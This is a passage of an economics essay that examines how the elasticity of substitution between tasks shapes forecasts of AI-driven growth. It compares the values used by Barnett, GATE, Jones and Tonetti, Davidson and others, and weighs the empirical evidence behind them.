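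An elasticity of 10 also means that no in-person task is essential. With a thousand times as much remote work as today, stopping all in-person work would reduce output by half a percent. Even with today's amount of remote work, the formula implies that 30 percent of output would remain if nobody farmed, nursed or repaired power lines. An elasticity of 10 might describe small shifts between the two kinds of work, but it cannot be right for every mix of the two.

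The two scenarios also differ in who gains. If there is a hundred times as much remote work and markets are competitive, the wage for in-person work more than doubles at σ = 0.5, while output does not quite double. At σ = 10, output rises 31-fold but that wage rises by only 38 percent. Remote work then earns 96 percent of all income, and machines do nearly all of it.

The ceiling also depends on the 34 percent weight, which assumes that every task is equally valuable. Dingel and Neiman, in a study that Barnett cites, found that jobs that can be done entirely from home account for 46 percent of US wages. Using 46 percent as the weight would raise the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 1.9 to 2.6.

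### Accountants and bricklayers

The reply's main objection is theoretical. Even if the elasticity is about 10 today, output could soon run into a bottleneck, because the economy-wide figure is an average over industries that use different mixes of remote and in-person work.

The reply shows this with two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Each combines remote and in-person work in its own CES function, and a further CES function combines the two products into total output. Economists call this arrangement a nested CES function:

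$$Y=\left[\beta\,a^{\rho_c}+(1-\beta)\,b^{\rho_c}\right]^{1/\rho_c},\qquad a=\left[\alpha_a R_a^{\rho_f}+(1-\alpha_a)N_a^{\rho_f}\right]^{1/\rho_f}$$

Here $a$ is the output of accounting and $b$ is the output of bricklaying, which has the same form as $a$ but its own weight $\alpha_b$. All quantities are relative to their starting levels. The exponent $\rho_f$ determines substitution within each industry, and $\rho_c$ determines how readily consumers replace one product with the other.

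The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of the two. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, derive the rule for capital and labour in manufacturing plants, and the same algebra applies to remote and in-person work:

$$\sigma_{\text{whole}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{within}}+\chi\,\sigma_{\text{between}},\qquad \chi=\frac{\sum_j \theta_j(\alpha_j-\bar\alpha)^2}{\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)}$$

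Here $\theta_j$ is industry $j$'s share of all costs, $\alpha_j$ is the share of remote work in that industry's costs, and $\bar\alpha$ is the average of those shares. The weight χ measures how much industries differ in their mix of remote and in-person work. If all industries use the same mix, χ is zero, and only substitution within industries counts. If some use only remote work and the rest only in-person work, χ is one, and all substitution happens when consumers switch products.

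In the reply's most extreme example, accounting makes up 34 percent of costs and is 75 percent remote, while bricklaying makes up 66 percent and is 25 percent remote, so remote work initially makes up 42 percent of all costs. (The reply gives 34 percent, which does not fit these weights.) χ is 0.23. The elasticity within each industry is 0.01, so firms need the two kinds of work in almost fixed proportions, but the elasticity between the products is 44. The weighted average is 0.77 × 0.01 + 0.23 × 44, or about 10.1.

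If remote work becomes plentiful, neither industry can use more of it without more in-person workers, so bricklayers move to accounting, which needs fewer in-person workers per unit of output. In-person work accounts for 58 of the total costs of 100. If all of it goes into accounting, where it makes up a quarter of costs, accounting output is worth 58/0.25 = 232 at the original prices. Total output is then about 2.3 times its old level and can rise no further.

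The next table compares this economy, with exactly fixed proportions inside each industry, to one whose elasticity stays at 10.1.

| Remote work | Output, constant elasticity | Output, two industries | Elasticity in the two-industry economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.1 |
| × 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 9.8 |
| × 4 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.7 |
| × 10 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| × 100 | 39 | 2.3 | 0 |
| × 1,000 | 383 | 2.3 | 0 |

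An economist who watched remote work quadruple would see no difference in output between the two economies. After remote work increases by another few percent, one economy stops gaining, while the other goes on to grow more than a hundredfold. The elasticity collapses in the economy that stops gaining because all of its flexibility came from moving workers out of bricklaying, and only the rigid accounting firms remain once no bricklayers are left to move.

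Other numbers give a much higher ceiling. In a version from the reply where accounting is 99 percent remote and bricklaying 1 percent, and the elasticity between products is 10, output rises about 50-fold, even though remote and in-person work can barely replace each other within either industry. The ceiling depends on how much in-person work is needed in the industry that needs the least, and on whether people will accept that industry's products in place of others.

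An elasticity of 44 between accounting and bricklaying is absurd, because hardly anyone would accept tax advice in place of a house. The reply uses that figure only because reproducing Barnett's starting value requires it, but this leads to a more damaging objection to Barnett than the example itself. The economy-wide elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticities inside firms and between their products, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If σ is 10 for the economy as a whole, at least one of them must be 10 or higher. Baqaee and Farhi's benchmark for consumers' choices between industries is 0.9. With that value, the economy-wide elasticity could be above one only if firms replaced in-person work easily, and the pandemic data do not show that they can.

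### Rigid firms in a flexible economy

Aggregation can also hide flexibility. Suppose, for example, that three offices write reports and sell them for 100 dollars each. The first needs one hour of human work and four hours of machine time per report, the second needs two of each, and the third needs four hours of human work and one of machine time. None can change its proportions, and each can write ten reports a day. A machine hour costs 10 dollars.

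If human work costs 20 dollars an hour, all three offices cover their costs, and together they use 70 hours of each input. If the wage rises to 30 dollars, the last office loses money and closes. The other two use 60 machine hours and 30 human hours between them. The 50 percent rise in the wage has doubled the ratio of machine to human work, which implies an elasticity of about 1.7 across the offices, even though σ is zero in each one.

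Houthakker's 1955 result rests on this mechanism. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, explains that it requires production units with fixed proportions, limited capacity and input needs that follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of extreme values. Total output then follows a Cobb-Douglas function, so σ is exactly one for the economy as a whole. The limit on capacity is essential because the best unit would otherwise produce everything.

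The long tail matters as much. At a wage of 50 dollars, only the first of the three offices survives, and the ratio of machine to human work is four. The ratio can never go higher, because no office uses a more machine-heavy mix. Houthakker's economy always has another unit further out in the tail, so the elasticity never falls.

Jones replaces Houthakker's many firms with one firm that can choose among many techniques. Each technique is an idea that works well only at a particular ratio of capital to labour. A firm that wants to produce at a very different ratio needs a different idea. The production function is then the outer edge of all known techniques, and its elasticity of substitution depends on which ideas people have found.

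In one simulation Jones drew an average of 500 techniques at a time, each with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.5. Across 1,000 such draws, a one percent increase in capital per worker raised output per worker by 0.325 percent on average, close to the third of a percent that a Cobb-Douglas function with the same parameters would give. The economy as a whole therefore had an elasticity of about one.

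But each time Jones chose a level of capital between the lowest and the highest for which a technique existed. Outside that range, a firm would have to stretch the most extreme technique, and the elasticity would fall back to 0.5. A thousandfold increase in remote work would probably take the economy far outside the range of existing techniques. The gains would then depend on how quickly people, or AI systems, invent ways of working that need very little in-person labour.

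### Chained AI tasks

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies Houthakker's approach to AI. In its theory, a firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps, so one step cannot substitute for another. The firm can assign several neighbouring steps to AI as a chain. A worker checks only the result of the last step, and if it is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain.

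In one example, a person would take 25, 6 and 8 minutes to do three steps (taking the unit of time to be a minute), and AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives only the last one to AI, and a unit of output takes 35.4 minutes of human time. If AI does all three as a chain, an attempt succeeds about 26 percent of the time and each check takes 4 minutes, so the expected human time falls to 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI the middle step too, even though a person is much better at it.

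The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two of four steps are fairly easy for AI and two are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does not use AI and needs 28 minutes. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. The same AI system can therefore replace labour in one workflow but not in another that has the same steps in a different order.

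To get from firms to the whole economy, Demirer and colleagues assume that firms differ in how effectively they use AI. Suppose manual labour takes up 40 percent of a firm's revenue, and checking AI output would take up 48 percent if the firm used AI perfectly. A firm that is 80 percent as effective spends 0.48/0.8 = 60 percent on checking and just breaks even. If the wage for checking falls by a quarter, firms that are only 60 percent as effective can also break even. These less effective firms need more checking per unit of output, so the economy's mix of labour shifts towards checking even though no firm has changed its own mix.

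If effectiveness is suitably distributed across firms, total output is a CES function of checking labour, manual labour and capital, with an elasticity that can take any value below one. Demirer and colleagues choose the elasticity first and then work out which distribution produces it. Their theory therefore shows that rigid workflows are compatible with a smooth CES economy, but it does not predict σ.

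Their function also holds only along a single line of input combinations. Every firm in the model needs the same amount of manual labour per unit of output, so the economy does too, whatever happens to wages. Extra checking labour therefore can't replace any missing manual labour in the model, although the CES formula, taken at face value, implies that plenty of it could replace some.

### Far from today's mix of work

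The aggregation results make σ look like a property of the whole economy at a particular time, although forecasters often treat it as a property of technology. It depends on what consumers accept as a replacement, which firms exist, how those firms order their work and which techniques people have invented. All of these would change in an economy with a thousand times as much cognitive work.

The elasticity may also depend on the size of the economy. Training an AI model for a task is a fixed cost, and Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) build a theory in *AI and Scale* in which the elasticity between labour and AI results from such costs instead of being constant. If it costs 100,000 dollars to train a model that then saves 4 dollars per document, a firm with 20,000 documents will keep its clerks and a firm with 30,000 will replace them. Economic growth could therefore make substitution easier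 without any change in technology.

A measured elasticity can thus mislead in either direction. It can be high at first and then fall, as in the two-industry example, where it starts at 10 and drops to zero. A low value may reflect only the techniques in use today. In the same example, a new way of doing accounts with 5 percent in-person work instead of 25 would raise the ceiling on output from about 2.3 to 11 times the original level, even if every firm stayed as rigid as before.

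A constant elasticity is a reasonable approximation for an economy that stays near its current mix of work. But σ matters least there, because Hulten's theorem implies that it hardly affects the gains from small improvements. For large changes, a constant σ is an assumption about production methods and products that nobody has seen yet. The outside reviewer of GATE objected to its fixed ρ for a similar reason.

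This counts more heavily against Barnett's estimate than against low ones. A constant σ above one implies that people could do without all in-person work, which is false if even one necessity still requires it. A constant σ below one allows for necessities, but it can still put the ceiling in the wrong place. The ceiling depends on how much human work essential products require once firms have reorganised around AI, which an average elasticity from today's economy does not measure.

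## What evidence supports the values modellers use

Few forecasters base σ on measured substitution between tasks. Most take it from research on the capital-labour elasticity or from a thought experiment, or choose a value that keeps the formula simple. The table below adds one model not yet discussed, from *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), which estimates what poorer countries would lose if AI reached them ten years late.

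| Model | σ | ρ | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 | 0.5 | −1 | An earlier task model and a capital-labour estimate |
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 0.3 | −2.33 | Capital-labour estimates, read as upper bounds |
| GATE, by Epoch AI | 0.61 | −0.65 | Capital-labour estimates, used directly |
| Davidson, goods and services | about 0.67 | about −0.5 | A thought experiment |
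| Latham-Proença | 1 | 0 | The form of earlier task models |
| Barnett, optimistic case | 10 | 0.9 | Remote work during the pandemic |

### How the modellers chose

GATE's value comes from a review of US research by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, which put the long-run capital-labour elasticity of the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI convert both ends of this range to ρ, giving −1.22 and −0.15, and average the two. They report −0.65, although their formula gives −0.69. This slip hardly matters because the corresponding values of σ are 0.61 and 0.59. Averaging the two elasticities directly would have given 0.66.

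The width of the range matters far more. If machines do 90 percent of tasks and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling on GATE's task total is 66 times the original level at σ = 0.45, about 345 times at the default, and 49 million times at σ = 0.87. Epoch AI also keep ρ at or below −0.2 so that tasks are always complements, which means users can't test what happens if tasks are substitutes.

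GATE also makes odd use of the estimates, which measure how easily capital replaces labour and are all below one. It applies them to substitution among tasks, but assumes an elasticity of exactly one between ordinary capital and the task total.

In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, citing a task model by Acemoglu and Restrepo and an estimate by the economist Young. They already argued in their slides that σ should be lower than the capital-labour elasticity. In March they repeated the argument, cited different estimates and lowered σ to 0.3.

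Davidson imagined copying the smartest people's minds into computers and running billions of them at a hundred times human speed. He thought they could speed up research enormously, but could do far less to supply goods and services if technology stayed the same. He therefore made the supply of goods depend much more on physical equipment than research does. His *Takeoff speeds report* limits the gain from unlimited cognitive work to fourfold, which implies a ρ of about −0.5. At that value, going from 100 billion to a trillion AI workers would raise output by only about a quarter.

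A thought experiment is weak evidence, but it addresses an economy with vastly more cognitive work than today's, for which there are no data. But Davidson's value describes substitution between cognitive work and capital, so we can't determine from it how easily one cognitive task replaces another.

Latham-Proença calls his tasks complements because doing a lot of one can't make up for skipping another. That is true at his chosen value of σ = 1, but doing more of one task can still raise output without limit. Setting σ to 1 also makes much of the acceleration happen earlier. Growth plus depreciation rises by about 13 percent for each further tenth of today's human tasks that machines take over. Growth starts at 2 percent a year, reaches 7.7 percent when machines have taken over half of these tasks and 12.1 percent at three quarters, and ends at an assumed 18 percent. Latham-Proença lists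 the support for his five main inputs, which do not include σ.

### Measuring the capital-labour elasticity

Economists estimate the capital-labour elasticity by comparing how much capital firms use per worker when wages are high or low relative to the rental price of capital. In its simplest form, the relation is

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma_{KL}\,\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where $\sigma_{KL}$ is the capital-labour elasticity. If wages are 10 percent higher in one city than in another, capital costs the same in both, and firms in the expensive city use 5 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5.

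Changes in technology complicate the estimate. Suppose wages and capital per worker both rise by 2 percent a year while the rental price of capital stays constant. The equation then gives an elasticity of one. But if each worker also becomes 2 percent more productive every year, the same figures fit any elasticity. At 0.5, for example, higher wages lead firms to use 1 percent more capital per worker each year, and workers' rising productivity leads them to add another 1 percent. National trends alone are therefore weak evidence about the elasticity, and economists need differences in wages or capital costs that are unrelated to technology.

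Oberfield and Raval compared US manufacturing plants in areas with different wages to estimate how much each plant substitutes capital for labour, then added the effect of customers switching between plants' products. They put the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole between 0.5 and 0.7. Customers' switching can account for much of this. For example, if substitution within plants has an elasticity of 0.3 and a weight of nine tenths, and customers' switching has an elasticity of 4 and a weight of one tenth, the elasticity for the sector is 0.67.

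Young (2025) used US industry accounts that include purchased materials and services as well as capital and labour. According to Jones and Tonetti, he found a capital-labour elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.5.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of one that many economists assume. They also tested whether journals and researchers had favoured some results over others. Studies with little data produce widely scattered estimates, and if authors leave out the low or negative ones, the published average is too high. This affects precise studies less, so comparing them with imprecise ones shows the size of the bias.

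Gechert and colleagues' estimate of the elasticity falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when they correct for publication bias and for methods they consider inferior. Publication bias accounts for at least half of the fall. The rest comes from giving less weight to comparisons between countries and to studies that ignore how firms respond to the cost of capital. The figure of 0.3 is therefore a prediction of what a well-designed study would find. It depends on their judgement about good design, but the case against an elasticity of one is strong.

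Knoblach and colleagues combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the United States to reach their range of 0.45 to 0.87. Gechert and colleagues reviewed an overlapping literature and arrived at 0.3. The choice between the two reviews has a large effect on forecasts. If Epoch AI had used 0.3, GATE would have the same σ as Jones and Tonetti's March version.

### How far σ lies below it

Jones and Tonetti are right that the capital-labour elasticity is an upper bound on σ, since it also reflects firms automating more tasks when wages rise. But their argument doesn't establish how large that response is.

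The formula by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo splits the capital-labour elasticity into σ and a term for reassigned tasks. A task that firms are about to automate costs the same whether a person or a machine does it. If people are also equally productive at all the remaining human tasks, the formula becomes

$$\sigma_{KL} = \sigma + \frac{a}{s_K}$$

Here $a$ is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that firms automate when wages rise by one percent relative to the rental price of capital, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. The next table uses a capital share of 35 percent, the average for US private business since 1950.

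| Remaining human tasks automated after a 10% wage rise | σ if the capital-labour elasticity is 0.3 | σ if it is 0.6 | σ if it is 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 1.5% | impossible | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 2.5% | impossible | impossible | 0.16 |

Starting from 0.6, which is close to GATE's value, σ falls to 0.3 if a 10 percent wage rise leads firms to automate about 1 percent of the remaining human tasks, and almost to zero if they automate 2 percent. A modest amount of reassignment is enough to lower σ from GATE's value to Jones and Tonetti's, but nobody has measured the share of tasks reassigned well enough to say whether it is 0, 1 or 2 percent.

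Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 without making this adjustment. They cite 0.3 as the mean capital-labour elasticity from Gechert and colleagues, along with the higher estimates from Oberfield and Raval and from Young. A σ of 0.3 is plausible if the capital-labour elasticity is 0.5 to 0.7, but if that elasticity is 0.3, the same σ implies that firms do not reassign any tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's own model implies far more reassignment than is consistent with the estimates. In its baseline variant, $a$ equals 1/μ in the long run, where μ is the parameter of 3.93 from their formula for capital's income share. A 10 percent wage rise therefore leads firms to automate about 2.5 percent of the remaining human tasks. Capital's long-run share of income is 36 percent, so reassignment adds 0.25/0.36, or 0.7, to the σ of 0.3. The model's capital-labour elasticity is therefore one, well above the 0.3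 to 0.7 they cite in support of their σ. The elasticity is one for any σ below one, because the formula for capital's income share makes the added term exactly 1 − σ.

The studies may miss most of the reassignment. A plant in a high-wage city can buy more of the machines already on the market, but redesigning its work around machines for new tasks can take decades. In that case, the measured elasticities are close to σ itself, and GATE's direct use of them is more defensible than it looks. If the studies instead capture all the reassignment, σ could be well below 0.3, but wages would influence automation much less than Jones and Tonetti's model assumes.

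The upper-bound argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a σ of one or more. But it supports any value from near zero to about 0.7, so it gives little reason to prefer 0.3 over 0.6.

### Estimates across tasks and goods

A few studies come closer to measuring substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cited a task model by Acemoglu and Restrepo for their earlier value, and that model took its elasticity of 0.5 from Anders Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*. Humlum used Danish records that link workers to manufacturing firms and their robot purchases. In his model of these firms, the elasticity between groups of occupations, such as production workers and technical staff, is about 0.5.

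An occupation consists of several tasks, and firms can move a task from one occupation to another. If machine operators become expensive, for instance, technicians can take over setting up the machines. That makes occupations look more substitutable than the tasks are, so Humlum's figure is probably also too high as an estimate of σ. It covers one sector in one country, and robots had taken over only a small part of that sector's work.

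Research on structural change, the long shift of spending and jobs from farming to manufacturing and then to services, gives estimates for the whole economy. In *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (2013), Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi fitted the same kind of model to postwar US data in two ways. The elasticity between farm goods, manufactures and services was about 0.85 when they grouped products by what consumers finally buy, and close to zero when they traced each purchase back to the industries that contributed to it.

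For example, a restaurant meal counted as a final purchase is a service, and people readily choose between eating out and cooking at home. But both meals need a farmer, a food processor and someone to cook, in fairly similar proportions. Tracing purchases back to industries comes closer to measuring tasks, so the result near zero is more relevant to σ. That result also depends on how much of the growth in services Herrendorf and colleagues attribute to rising incomes and how much to rising prices. Three sectors are also a very coarse division of the economy's work.

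Supply disruptions offer a more direct test because firms have no time to reorganise. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, American subsidiaries of Japanese companies lost some of the parts they normally imported. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) found that the subsidiaries' output fell roughly in proportion to their imports, which implies an elasticity close to zero. *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (Atalay, 2017) also found very little substitution between the materials that US industries buy from one another.

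Parts shortages lasting a few months are weak evidence about substitution between tasks over ten years, because materials differ from tasks and firms have more time to adapt over a decade. A carmaker that can't replace a missing sensor this month can redesign the car to use a different one by next year. A σ near zero is reasonable for forecasts of sudden changes over a year or two, but the estimates of around 0.5 are more relevant over several decades. Many AI forecasts cover five to ten years, which fall between these horizons.

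### What past automation implies

The slides from January contain more evidence about σ, although Jones and Tonetti present it only as a check on their results. For several values of σ, they calculate the baseline part of productivity growth, which is how fast people improve at their tasks plus any gains that help every task equally. Each figure in the table is an upper limit, in percent a year.

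| Sector | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −4.3 |
| Agriculture | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −3.4 |
| Computers | 11.3 | 9.9 | 7.1 | −1.4 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −6.0 |
| Retail trade | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| Software | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.7 | −8.1 |

At σ = 0.75, the baseline in private business falls by at least 4.3 percent a year. This implies that the same person doing the same tasks would have lost about 96 percent of their productivity between 1950 and 2023, which is absurd. At σ = 0.5, the loss would be about half, which is still hard to believe. Only a σ below roughly 0.3 avoids any decline in private business.

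Capital's share of income stayed fairly stable while machines took over more tasks, so improvements in the machines must have held it down. That effect weakens as σ approaches one, so a higher σ requires machines to have improved faster. At σ = 0.75, they must have improved by 15.8 percentage points a year more than people. Since total factor productivity in private business grew by only 1.2 percent a year, something else must have been getting much worse.

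This is some of the best support for a low σ, but it depends on the automation rate that Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT. If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the baseline in private business would be positive even at σ = 0.5 and turn negative only above about 0.63. GATE's value of 0.61 would then fit the record too. The support also depends on the assumption that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average human task.

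Jones and Tonetti find a further hint in the productivity of capital. In private business, capital's productivity term, which includes both the quality of machines and the number of tasks they do, fell by about 1 percent a year. Young had found a similar decline with his data. The decline seems strange when machines are visibly improving, but automation explains it if σ is below one, because the same capital has to cover more tasks.

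However, the decline appears in only three of the six sectors in the March version, and capital's productivity rose quickly in agriculture and computers. The decline could also come from mismeasurement, since output per unit of capital will seem to fall if statisticians overstate how much capital grows.

### Computers' share of income

Jones and Tonetti also cite the fall in computers' share of private business income after 2000, from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as evidence that σ is below one. Computing became much cheaper over the same period.

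The direction fits, but the size does not. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, give the relevant relation for AI capital:

$$\ln\frac{s_{AI}}{s_L} = \text{constant} + (\sigma_{AI}-1)\,\ln\frac{w}{r_{AI}}$$

Here $s_{AI}$ and $s_L$ are the income shares of AI capital and labour, $r_{AI}$ is the rental price of AI capital, and $\sigma_{AI}$ is the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour. When AI capital becomes cheaper relative to wages, its income share rises if $\sigma_{AI}$ is above one and falls if it is below one.

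The table applies the same relation to computers and all other inputs. It starts from the 4.3 percent share and assumes that computers keep doing the same tasks.

| Fall in the relative price of computing | Predicted share at σ = 0.3 | Predicted share at σ = 0.61 | σ that would give the actual 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.84 |
| Hundredfold | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| Thousandfold | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.95 |

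If σ is 0.3 and the price of computers has fallen a hundredfold, computers should now earn about 0.2 percent of income, but they earn 3.0 percent. Either substitution is much easier than Jones and Tonetti assume, or computers have taken over many more tasks since 2000. They have clearly taken over some, including navigation and film editing. But for a σ of 0.3 to fit the actual share, new tasks would have to have raised computers' income relative to all other income about 17-fold, or about 3.4-fold if the price fell only tenfold.

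New tasks must also explain why computers' income share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s even as computers became cheaper. Without new tasks, that rise would imply a σ above one. The series alone can't separate the effect of new tasks from the effect of σ. Epoch AI instead assume a value for σ and use computing's share of world output, which had risen to about 0.1 percent by the 2000s, to infer that machines could do about 10 percent of tasks. A different σ would have given a different automated share.

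Other causes could also have lowered the share. The peak of 4.3 percent came during the dot-com boom, when firms bought more computers than they needed. The decline is about half as large when measured from the earlier level of 3.7 percent. Interest rates were also lower for much of the period after 2000. Lower rates reduce the rental price of any kind of capital, and they also reduce its share of income if firms don't buy much more of it in response.

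Some of the income may also have moved from hardware to software, since Bontadini and colleagues report rising income shares for software-related assets. The series predates most of the boom in AI hardware. They put worldwide sales of AI chips at about 180 billion dollars in 2025.

Cloud computing is less likely to explain the pattern across the whole economy. When a law firm rents computing power from Amazon instead of owning servers, Amazon earns the capital income that the firm used to earn. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that renting mostly moves capital income from the industries that use AI to those that provide it, and leaves the total roughly unchanged. The total can change if providers have enough market power to charge far more than the equipment costs them.

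For individual industries, however, the same accounting practice can badly distort estimates of the elasticity. Suppose a law firm pays 20 million dollars a year in wages and earns 1 million on AI software it owns. When AI becomes cheaper, the firm also starts spending 1 million a year on AI subscriptions. The ratio of AI income to wages rises from a twentieth to a tenth, but national accounts treat the subscriptions as purchased services, so the measured ratio stays at a twentieth. An economist using the measured ratio would conclude that the elasticity is one. The true elasticity must be above one, because the actual ratio doubled as the price of AI fell.

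The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules partly corrects this by treating some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as the user's own investment. It does not cover ordinary subscriptions or pay-per-use access to AI models, which Bontadini and colleagues consider the fastest-growing part of AI-related cloud spending.

They propose two indicators of how far AI has spread, AI capital's share of income and the fall in its rental price. Besides the accounting problem, they warn that a handful of AI developers account for most of the investment, so an estimate from national data may mainly describe those companies. They also expect firms to need time to reorganise before they can use AI well. Until then, the income share will respond less to falling prices than it will later. An elasticity estimated in 2026 could therefore be accurate for the next two or three years but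 too low for a twenty-year forecast.

Their own estimates and simulations are consistent with both weak links and too little investment in reorganisation. These explanations have very different implications for growth, because firms can reorganise within a decade but may never be able to do without an essential human task.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to set off unlimited growth. In his model this happens if the elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs is above one, meaning that computers can easily replace those inputs. The economy then relies more and more on computers as they improve, and its growth rate approaches their much higher rate of improvement.

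If the economy is approaching a singularity, consumers should spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest, capital should earn a growing share of income, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of Nordhaus's tests counted against this. Capital's share of income was rising, but so slowly that on current trends a singularity was still around a century away.

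Aghion and colleagues showed that fast automation can raise the capital share even when tasks are complements, so a rising share would not prove that σ is above one. Steady productivity growth does not prove that σ is below one either, because even rapidly improving inputs add little to growth while they are a small part of the economy.

The tests are better at ruling out high values of σ. Suppose computers start with 4 percent of income and their relative price falls by 20 percent a year. If they keep doing the same tasks and σ is 2, their share reaches half of all income after about 14 years. Any spread to new tasks would make the share rise faster. At σ = 1.1, reaching half takes about 140 years, and a rise that slow would be hard to notice in the data so far.

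Computers' share of income was lower in the 2020s than in the 1980s. That is very hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 2 or more between computers and the rest of the economy, let alone Barnett's 10. AI could still be a better substitute for human work than earlier computers were. If so, its share of income should rise quickly as it becomes cheaper. This should also happen in industries that only use AI, once statisticians count their AI subscriptions as capital.

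## How fast tasks are automated, and whether some stay human

Forecasters who agree on σ can still disagree about growth by a factor of six, because they expect machines to take over human tasks at different speeds. If machine work is plentiful in each newly automated task and displaced workers move to tasks not yet automated, automation at rate x adds x/(1 − σ) to annual growth. The table applies this formula to two rates that Jones and Tonetti measured and to a much faster one.

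| Automation rate x | Time to halve the human tasks | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (US private business) | 41 years | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 4.2% a year (computer industry) | 17 years | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 14% | 25% |

Doubling σ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises growth by three quarters, while raising the automation rate from its historical level to 10 percent makes growth almost six times as high. At the historical automation rate, 14 percent growth would require a σ of 0.88, just above the top of the range from which Epoch AI derived GATE's value.

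This is why models with complementary tasks forecast growth ranging from 2 percent to more than 20. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation starts from σ = 0.3 and the historical automation rate. GATE uses a σ of 0.61 and forecasts growth of 20 percent a year at 30 percent automation, which by the same formula implies an automation rate of about 8 percent. Automation would add 4.4 percent a year with GATE's σ and the historical rate, and 11 percent with σ = 0.3 and GATE's rate, so most of the gap comes from the pace of automation.

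The share of tasks automated is harder to compare across models than the rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti's share, 81 percent in 2023, includes all the tasks machines have taken over, even those automated before 1950. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights tasks by wages, which leaves out most of that work. If AI took over 30 percent of the tasks people do today, Davidson's measure would rise from zero to 30 percent, but Jones and Tonetti's only from 81 to 87 percent.

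### Is a rate of 10 percent plausible?

No automation rate in the US record comes close to that. Jones and Tonetti's automated shares imply a rate of 1.6 percent a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 percent from 1975 to 2000, and 1.7 percent since. The rate changed little when computers and the internet arrived.

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, expects many more industries to automate completely because digital technology grows so much faster than the economy. He cites an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 percent a year from the 1980s. But the automation rate stayed below 2 percent throughout that period, so growth in computing capacity was not enough by itself to bring rapid automation. AI could be different because it learns from examples, whereas programmers had to spell out each step for earlier software. There is a hint of this in the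 software industry, where Jones and Tonetti find that the automation rate has risen substantially over time, to more than 4 percent a year.

A high automation rate also depends on computing power, as well as on what AI can do. Davidson distinguishes between AI that can perform a task and AI that can fully automate it, which requires enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion that are just as good. When automation moves workers into other tasks, output rises, but those tasks become harder to automate because replacing more people takes more computing power.

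Organisations also have to adopt the technology. Davidson notes that if regulation and other barriers took many decades to overcome, the economic effects would come slowly even if AI improved quickly. He also considers that organisations might adopt more advanced AI with shorter delays, and the economy would then change faster than the technology.

### Three long-run cases

The automation rate determines growth until every task that can be automated has been. After that, growth depends on whether people still do any tasks.

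| Long-run case | Growth of output per person | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of tasks is never automated | Falls to the rate at which people improve | Falls to zero |
| Machines do every task from some date on | Keeps rising | Rises to 100% |
| The human share shrinks by a constant fraction each year | Settles at x/(1 − σ) plus the rate at which people improve | Can settle in between |

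Suppose people keep 5 percent of the tasks forever. Unlimited machine work in the other 95 percent then multiplies output by 3.6 if σ = 0.3 and by 89 if σ = 0.6. If all displaced workers move to the remaining 5 percent, output is instead multiplied by 72 and about 1,800, respectively.

These gains are measured from an economy with no automation, and the United States has already made some of them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks and accounted for 42 percent of income in 2023. If that is right and all tasks are alike, raising the automated share of tasks to 95 percent, with unlimited machine work, would multiply output by about 8.5 at σ = 0.3 and 64 at σ = 0.6. Over 30 years, that is average growth of 7 or 15 percent a year.

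Growth then falls because more machine work no longer adds anything. Only improvement in people still raises output per person, and Jones and Tonetti set that improvement at 0.5 percent a year, which they say they chose "via introspection". Growth settles at the same rate whether people keep 5 percent or 0.1 percent of the tasks. A smaller human share only raises the level output reaches before growth settles.

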